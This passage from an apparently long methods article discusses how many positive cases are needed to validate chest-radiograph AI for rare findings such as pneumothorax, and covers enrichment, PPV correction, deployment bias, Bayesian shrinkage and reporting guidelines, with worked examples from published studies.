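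A precision target can vary with the claim, but it depends on a guess at the sensitivity, and a researcher can set it loosely. Requiring a minimum lower bound avoids much of this. Judging the result then involves no guess, and a very small test cannot pass even with a perfect score. With a two-sided 95% interval, a test needs at least 17 positive cases to reach a lower bound of 80%, 36 to reach 90%, and 72 to reach 95%. A developer with few cases can still try, but risks failing.

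It therefore seems best to base claims of good performance on a lower bound set in advance for each finding, and to use a power calculation to decide how many cases to collect. The bound should depend on how much a missed case would harm the patient, and 80% looks low for a tool that doctors might use to rule out a pneumothorax. A paper can still report results that don't support a claim of good performance, with their counts and intervals.

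The table below summarizes the numbers, which all assume correct labels and one radiograph per patient. If patients contribute several radiographs, the counts must be multiplied by the design effect. The power calculations use a two-sided 95% interval and 80% power.

| Claim about sensitivity | Minimum positive cases |
| --- | --- |
| It is below 90% (if truly 50%) | 10 |
| It is about 90%, within 15 points | 16 (exact method: about 21) |
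| It is about 90%, within 10 points | 35 (exact method: about 44) |
| It is about 90%, within 5 points | 139 (exact method: 158) |
| It is about 90%, within 3 points | 385 (exact method: 417) |
| It is at least 90%, one-sided, with no misses | 29 |
| It is at least 95%, one-sided, with no misses | 59 |
| It is above 80% (if truly 95%) | 42 |
| It is above 80% (if truly 90%) | 108 |
| It is above 80% for each of 12 findings (if truly 90%) | about 200 per finding |
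| It is above 90% (if truly 95%) | about 240 |
| It is above 85% (if truly 90%) | about 360 |

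## Finding more positive cases, and reporting results when there are too few

At the rate in the Madrid emergency study, a hospital that takes 10,000 chest radiographs a year sees about 38 pneumothoraces. Collecting 108 of them would take almost three years, and collecting as many cases of a finding ten times rarer would take about 28 years. Testers therefore look for faster ways to get positive cases, but each of these changes which patients end up in the test set.

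### Searching the reports

A text search through old radiology reports can find years of cases in minutes. Searching for "pneumothorax" also returns every report that rules one out, so someone has to read the matches. More seriously, the search misses any pneumothorax that the original radiologist didn't mention. Suppose radiologists mention 80% of pneumothoraces, and an AI detects 95% of those but only 40% of the rest, which are mostly faint. The AI's true sensitivity is 84%, but testing it on cases found by searching reports will give an estimate of about 95%. Adding more cases from the same search will only narrow the confidence interval around that incorrect estimate.

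Kaviani, Digumarthy and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of a Chest Radiography AI Algorithm for Detection of Missed or Mislabeled Findings*, searched databases of 13 million reports for addenda, the corrections that radiologists attach to finished reports. Of 3,469 chest radiograph reports with an addendum, they kept 279 in which the first version had missed a finding or put it on the wrong side. The commercial product qXR detected 80 of 95 pneumothoraces in these cases (84%). These cases are presumably harder than average, so the figure may understate how often qXR detects pneumothorax in general. The search also can't find errors that nobody noticed.

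CT reports are a third source of positive cases. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Software in Detecting Pneumothorax on Supine Chest Radiographs* started from CT scans of emergency and intensive care patients at the University of Tokyo Hospital, then selected supine radiographs taken within six hours of the scan. This method can find pneumothoraces that nobody saw on the radiograph, but only in patients who were ill enough, or whose diagnosis was unclear enough, to need a CT.

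Testers who combine these sources should record how they found each case, so they can check whether sensitivity differs between cases found through radiograph reports and cases found through CT.

### Enrichment and the corrected PPV

Positive cases found by a search usually go into an enriched test set. Carey's *U.K. group evaluates CE-marked AI tools for pneumothorax accuracy* describes a comparison of nine products on 394 curated radiographs. At the Madrid rate, 394 consecutive radiographs would contain one or two pneumothoraces.

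Suppose an AI has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. A tester takes 1,000 consecutive radiographs, four of which show a pneumothorax, and adds 196 radiographs of typical pneumothoraces from the archive.

| | Enriched test set | 10,000 ordinary radiographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumothoraces | 200 | 40 |
| Detected | 180 | 36 |
| Radiographs without a pneumothorax | 996 | 9,960 |
| False alarms | 50 | 498 |
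| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 95% | 95% |
| PPV | 78% | 7% |

Enrichment makes the sensitivity estimate far more precise and leaves specificity alone, but the PPV of 78% applies to no real hospital. If a paper gives sensitivity and specificity, a reader can put them into the PPV formula with the local prevalence. If it gives only the PPV and the number of positive cases, there is a shortcut using odds, where the odds of a proportion x are x/(1 − x):

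new PPV odds = old PPV odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds).

In the example, the old PPV odds are 180 to 50, or 3.6. The prevalence odds fall 50-fold, so the PPV odds fall to 0.072, a PPV of 7%.

If the added cases are not typical, sensitivity needs a correction too. CXRDetectAI, for example, detected 164 of 167 large pneumothoraces and 21 of 23 small ones. At a hospital where half of all pneumothoraces are small, the expected sensitivity would be the average of 98% and 91%, or 95%, instead of the reported 97%. The corrected figure has a margin of error of about six points either way, more than twice the original margin, because half of it depends on the 23 small cases. The correction can account only for recorded differences between cases.

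### The Danish comparison of four products

A 2023 study in *Radiology* compared four commercial products with the reports of 72 radiologists on 2,040 adult chest radiographs from four Danish hospitals. Diagnostic Imaging lists the products as Annalise Enterprise CXR, Milvue's SmartUrgencies, Siemens' AI-Rad Companion and Oxipit's ChestEye, which the Catalan study also tested. The Danish team aimed for at least 75 cases of each finding. They had 393 cases of airspace disease, 365 pleural effusions and 78 pneumothoraces, according to RSNA's *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-ray* (2023).

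Sensitivity for pneumothorax ranged from 63% to 90%, which fits 49 and 70 detections out of 78 cases. The Wilson intervals are 52% to 73% and 81% to 95%, so the target of 75 cases was enough to separate the best result from the worst, but would not have been enough to rank products a few points apart. The team ran one product at two thresholds, so part of the spread may come from the choice of threshold.

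PPV for pneumothorax was 56% to 86% for the AI products and 96% for the radiologists. RSNA describes the radiographs as consecutive, but 78 pneumothoraces in 2,040 is a prevalence of 3.8%, ten times the rate in Madrid. A rate that high suggests that the sample was enriched for pneumothorax, or that it included many patients whose doctors were following up a known one. Either way, the PPVs don't carry over to a hospital with fewer. The odds formula gives the figures for the Madrid rate:

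| | PPV in the Danish study (prevalence 3.8%) | PPV at a prevalence of 0.38% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest AI result | 56% | 11% |
| Highest AI result | 86% | 37% |
| Radiologists' reports | 96% | about 70% |

The recalculated figures may be somewhat too low, because they assume that specificity stays the same. The products raised more false alarms on radiographs with several findings, and 600 of the 1,962 Danish radiographs without a pneumothorax had four or more. Specificity would probably be higher at a hospital with healthier patients. But even halving the false alarms would raise the lowest PPV only from 11% to about 20%.

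### The challenge dataset

*The Challenge Dataset*, a 2022 Ontario study by Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues, used enrichment to look for failures. They propose that a hospital assemble a small set of its own difficult and dangerous cases before buying an AI. They built one with 410 images for an unnamed product meant to move abnormal radiographs up the reading list. The developer had reported a sensitivity of 95.9%.

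| Images | Abnormal images flagged | Sensitivity (95% exact interval) | Gap from the developer's figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 recent radiographs, about half abnormal | about 94 of 125 | 75.2% (66.8% to 82.4%) | 20.7 points |
| Critical findings | 21 of 40 | 52.5% (36.1% to 68.5%) | 43.4 points |
| Unusual findings | 10 of 20 | 50% (27.2% to 72.8%) | 45.9 points |
| Solitary findings (only one on the image) | 10 of 20 | 50% (27.2% to 72.8%) | 45.9 points |
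| Pneumothorax with a chest tube | 12 of 20 | 60% (36.0% to 80.9%) | 35.9 points |
| Pneumothorax without a chest tube | 12 of 20 | 60% (36.0% to 80.9%) | 35.9 points |

The gap of 43 percentage points for critical findings has a reported interval of 27 to 60. Even a gap of 27 points would be alarming, so 40 cases were enough to show that the product's sensitivity on these images fell far short of the developer's figure of 95.9%. The interval comes from subtracting each end of the sensitivity interval from 95.9%, which treats the developer's figure as exact.

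The 43-point shortfall also combines two gaps. On ordinary radiographs from the same hospital, the product's sensitivity was 21 points below the advertised figure. Sensitivity was another 23 points lower for critical findings, with an interval of roughly 5 to 40. The first gap is better evidence about the developer's validation, and the second about the difficulty of the cases.

The hospital also should not expect a sensitivity of 52.5% for critical findings in practice. Half of the 40 images were the latest emergency cases that radiologists had marked as critical, and the other half were less common conditions chosen by the team. Sanayei and colleagues report only that the product flagged 21 images in total. If 14 of those were from the emergency half and seven were from the chosen half, the sensitivity for ordinary emergency patients would be 70%. Some of the unusual cases may also fall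 outside the ten lung, pleural and mediastinal conditions the product was designed to find.

The AI's results were equal with and without a chest tube, so there is no sign that it used the tube to recognize pneumothorax. But with only 20 images in each group, the data are compatible with a true difference of 30 points in either direction. And because the product only classifies images as normal or abnormal, a flag does not prove that it detected the pneumothorax.

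A set like this seems most useful for finding individual failures. The product and three research models all missed an obvious pneumomediastinum, which can be a surgical emergency. One image is too few to estimate sensitivity, but the miss is a good reason for the hospital to look for more such cases before relying on the software. Sanayei and colleagues estimate that a hospital with 40,000 studies a year could collect over 80% of the images in six months and 96% in a year. The last 4%, which included critical and unusual findings, needed three years of data.

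### Borrowing cases for an early check

The 2025 proposal *A Seamless Design* uses enrichment only temporarily. Testers recruit consecutive patients from the start. After 10% to 30% of them have joined, the testers add known positive cases from elsewhere until half the patients have the condition. If sensitivity or specificity is then below a preset limit, they stop the study. Otherwise, they continue recruiting and exclude the added cases from the final analysis.

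In one of its invented examples, the test has a sensitivity of 89% at the early check, when most of the positive cases are borrowed, and 82% at the end, after the borrowed cases have been removed. The borrowed cases were easier than the ones in the clinic, so keeping them would have made the published figure too high.

Reusing the consecutive patients in both analyses could in principle bias the final result, because only studies that did well early on continue to the end. The bias was negligible in the proposal's 7,776 simulated scenarios, but all of them had a prevalence between 10% and 30%. For pneumothorax, at a prevalence of 0.38%, a study with 108 positive cases needs about 28,400 radiographs, and a check after the first tenth would need about 2,800 borrowed positive cases to balance the negatives. A tester could borrow 50 or 100 instead, which is enough to catch a bad product. The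 final analysis would still need all 28,400 or so radiographs, since every case in it must come from consecutive patients, so the design saves the most money when the product fails the early check.

### Pooling hospitals

Several hospitals can reach a target number of positive cases sooner than one, but often one of them supplies most of the cases. Kaviani and colleagues drew on seven hospitals, but 95 of the 100 radiographs in their pneumothorax group came from one. As in the study from Turkey and Bulgaria, the evidence on pneumothorax was less multicenter than the project as a whole.

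Pooling can also create a difference between positives and negatives that is unrelated to disease. Suppose the pneumothoraces come from one hospital's intensive care unit, where staff use portable X-ray machines, and the negatives come from another hospital's outpatient clinic. An AI that responds to the look of a portable image will then separate the two groups very well. Sanayei and colleagues cite a COVID-19 classifier whose AUC fell 30 points when researchers applied it to a second dataset. To prevent this, each hospital should contribute both positives and negatives, from the same machines and wards where possible.

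A pooled interval describes the average over the hospitals in the study, weighted by their number of cases. If true sensitivity averages 85% across hospitals with a standard deviation of five points, about one hospital in 20 lies outside the range from 75% to 95%. A study with thousands of cases would estimate the 85% very precisely, but a new hospital still wouldn't know where in that range its own sensitivity falls.

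### Counting cases after deployment

Once a hospital uses an AI every day, positive cases accumulate without a special study. The Tokyo team took its CT scans from the first two years after the hospital adopted the software. A hospital group that takes 40,000 chest radiographs a year would, at the Madrid rate, see 152 pneumothoraces a year and reach 108 in under nine months.

The labels are the weak point. If the radiologist sees the AI's answer before writing the report, the report is no longer an independent reference standard. Suppose radiologists confirm every pneumothorax that the AI flags, and notice a share r of those it misses. An AI with a true sensitivity of s then appears to have a sensitivity of

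s / (s + (1 − s)r).

If an AI detects 60% of positive cases and radiologists catch half of those it misses, its apparent sensitivity is 75%, because cases that both miss aren't counted. The less carefully radiologists check the unflagged images, the higher this figure is. Sanayei and colleagues cite mammography research in which radiologists with an error-prone computer aid missed more than those without one, so radiologists may well catch a smaller share of the AI's misses after deployment.

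Rereading a random sample of unflagged radiographs can give an unbiased estimate of how many cases an AI misses when a finding is common, but it is nearly useless when the finding is rare. If 38 of 10,000 radiographs show a pneumothorax, an AI with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would leave about 9,470 unflagged, including about four with a pneumothorax. A random sample of 500 unflagged radiographs would have about a one-in-five chance of including any of those four. It is more efficient to find pneumothoraces through records that don't depend on the radiograph, such as later CT scans, chest drain procedures and discharge diagnoses, and then check whether the AI flagged them.

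A software update can change sensitivity, so cases from different versions need separate counts, at least at first. A team that checks results every month and raises an alarm at the first bad one will have many false alarms, so it should decide in advance what will trigger an alarm. For the rarest findings, monitoring may yield only a handful of cases while a version is in use, so it makes more sense to investigate each miss than to calculate a percentage.

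### Bayesian shrinkage

When there is no way to get more cases, a tester can bring in outside information instead. Bayesian shrinkage combines the observed result with a prior, a starting assumption about the sensitivity that counts as a certain number of imaginary cases. With a prior worth C cases at a sensitivity of m, and k detections among n real cases, the estimate is

(C × m + k) / (C + n).

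A prior worth 20 cases at 80% sensitivity adds 16 imaginary detections out of 20 to the observed results. An AI that detects two of two real cases then has an estimated sensitivity of 18 out of 22, or 82%, instead of 100%. The next table applies the same prior to other results. A 95% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the prior is right.

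| Detected | Raw sensitivity (95% exact interval) | Shrunk estimate (95% credible interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 of 2 | 100% (16% to 100%) | 82% (64% to 95%) |
| 18 of 20 | 90% (68% to 99%) | 85% (73% to 94%) |
| 0 of 1 | 0% (0% to 98%) | 76% (56% to 91%) |
| 0 of 12 | 0% (0% to 26%) | 50% (33% to 67%) |

In the first row, 82% is a much better guess than 100%, but nearly all of it comes from the prior, which on its own has an interval of 60% to 94%. The two real cases hardly changed that interval, and a reader who sees only "82% (64% to 95%)" might think that someone had measured it.

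The prior usually comes from the AI's results on other findings. Its strength then depends on how much true sensitivity varies between findings. A prior worth C cases implies a standard deviation of

√(m(1 − m)/(C + 1)),

which is about nine points for 20 cases at 80%. In the four-hospital study of hChestXR, the seven findings had a mean sensitivity of 80% and, after removing the variation due to chance, a standard deviation of about eight points. A prior worth a little over 20 cases is therefore reasonable for that product, if the new finding resembles the seven. The Catalan study is a different matter. ChestEye detected all five hiatal hernias, half of the consolidations and none of the 12 cases of hilar prominence. With so much variation, the other findings say little about the next one, and an honest prior would be worth a few cases at most.

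Borrowing information is easiest to defend when the information is about the same product and the same finding at another hospital. It is also reasonable between findings that look alike, had similar amounts of training data and have labels of similar quality. It is hard to defend when the AI may be unable to detect the finding at all, because its developers never trained it on that finding or use a different name for the finding.

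In the last row of the table, the product detected none of the 12 cases. This is strong evidence of a failure, but shrinkage raises the estimate to a mediocre 50%, with an interval that doesn't overlap the exact interval. The tester can catch this by checking how likely the result is under the prior. The chance of missing all 12 is about one in 300,000, so the prior does not fit this finding and the tester should drop it. With only one case, the check can't reveal the problem, because the prior gives a 20% chance of missing it. A product that can't detect pneumomediastinum would then get an estimate of 76%. Shrunk estimates should therefore always appear next to the raw counts.

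### What to put in the results table

A results table for rare findings needs little more than the counts. The one below is for an invented test on 1,000 radiographs.

| Finding | Detected / positive cases | Sensitivity (95% exact interval) | False alarms / negatives | Analysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pleural effusion | 88/100 | 88% (80% to 94%) | 45/900 | Planned main result |
| Hilar prominence | 0/12 | (0% to 26%) | 3/988 | Exploratory |
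| Pneumothorax | 2/2 | (16% to 100%) | 20/998 | Exploratory |
| Pneumomediastinum | 0/0 | no positive cases | 1/1,000 | Exploratory |

The heading includes the interval method because other methods would give different limits. The last row stays in because readers could otherwise assume that the test covered pneumomediastinum, and because the false alarms in that row are still informative. The final column shows which result the testers committed to before they saw the data. Notes under the table can give the number of patients and explain how the testers counted doubtful outputs.

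Raw counts also let readers find mistakes. For pleural effusion, Kaviani and colleagues report a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 17%. But their table lists nine detections, five misses, one correct negative and no false alarms, which would make sensitivity 64% and specificity 100%. Swapping the misses and false alarms reproduces the published percentages, so the two columns were probably reversed in that row. Even then, the specificity is based on only six radiographs without effusion. With the same correction, pooling all five findings gives 222 detections out of 243, or 91%, but the abstract reports an overall sensitivity of 96%.

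### Withholding small-count results

Some testers would rather publish no estimate below a minimum number of positive cases. The best reason is that people repeat percentages without their intervals. The Madrid study reported its 100% for pneumothorax with a very wide interval, but someone who repeats the result in a meeting or a sales brochure will say only "100%". Very small counts may also make individual patients identifiable, particularly at a small hospital.

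But if hospitals withhold their counts, later reviews can't combine them. If ten hospitals each tested the same product on three pneumothoraces and published the counts, a review would have 30 cases. If the product detected all 30, the lower end of the exact interval would be 88%. Testers could also abuse a minimum number of cases for reporting by choosing it after seeing the data. A developer could set it at two to report a result of two out of two, or at three to withhold a result of zero out of two.

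The invented table is a compromise between the two. It gives the counts and the interval for every finding, but omits the percentage for findings with fewer than 20 positive cases. The same rule could apply to abstracts, where such percentages cause most of the harm.

### What reporting guidelines ask for

Much of this is already in the standard checklists. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 essential items for reports on the accuracy of any diagnostic test. As summarized in *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*, these include confidence intervals for the accuracy estimates, the definition of the cutoffs and how missing data were handled. Other items include a cross tabulation of the test results against the reference standard, how indeterminate results were handled, and the intended sample size with the reasons for it.

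*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, September 2025) extended the STARD list to AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, STARD-AI keeps STARD's core principles and adds guidance on where the data came from, who labeled them and how, external evaluation, and fairness.

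CLAIM, the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging, covers AI imaging studies more broadly. *Performance of Commercial Deep Learning-Based Radiation Dose Optimization Software in Pediatric Radiology* lists the items in its 2024 update, which include the intended sample size, the source of the reference labels and the variability between readers. The update also recommends the term "reference standard" over "ground truth" because the labels may be wrong.

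These are rules about reporting, so a study with two positive cases can satisfy all of them. They also apply to a study as a whole, so a paper on 30 findings that cross-tabulates only "normal" against "abnormal" could claim to have followed the checklist, even though each rare finding needs its own table.

Studies often omit the STARD items that matter most when counts are small. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting of diagnostic accuracy studies published in European Radiology?* examined 114 studies from 2015 and 2019. Three items each appeared in fewer than 20% of them: the cross tabulation, an explanation of the sample size, and how indeterminate results were handled. Without the cross tabulation, readers have to reconstruct the counts from percentages, which may not be possible.

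Technical papers are worse at reporting uncertainty. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence intervals uncovered*, read all 221 segmentation papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image computing. Only one reported confidence intervals, and 55% gave no measure of variability, while 83% claimed to beat the state of the art. Christodoulou and colleagues could estimate the missing intervals for 77 of the papers. The median width was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, three times the median lead of the best method over the second best. These figures do not apply to sensitivity, because segmentation scores are averages over images, but technical papers that report sensitivity probably also tend to leave out intervals.

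Later reviews of narrower fields suggest limited improvement. *AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours* (2025) reviewed 325 studies and found that they reported, on average, about 20 of CLAIM's 38 points on methods. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis* (2026) found that studies on inflammation around dental implants met 73% of the CLAIM items on average, but only one justified its sample size and few gave any estimate of uncertainty.

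### Rewriting an overconfident claim

For lung nodules, the abstract by Kaviani and colleagues gives a sensitivity of 96%, a specificity of 100% and an accuracy of 96%. It concludes that the AI "could accurately detect mislabeled and missed findings". The AI detected 51 nodules, missed two, and did not flag the one radiograph without a nodule. The specificity of 100% is therefore based on a single radiograph, and its exact confidence interval is 2.5% to 100%. Of the 54 radiographs in the nodule group, 38 came from one hospital, and biopsies confirmed cancer in two patients.

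A sound version of the claim would be longer and less impressive:

> The AI detected 51 of 53 lung nodules that radiologists had missed or placed on the wrong side in their first reports and later corrected (96%; exact 95% interval 87% to 99.5%). About 70% of the radiographs came from one hospital. Only one radiograph had no nodule, so specificity and PPV remain unknown. The sample excludes nodules that nobody noticed, and it has only two confirmed cancers, too few to estimate sensitivity for lung cancer.
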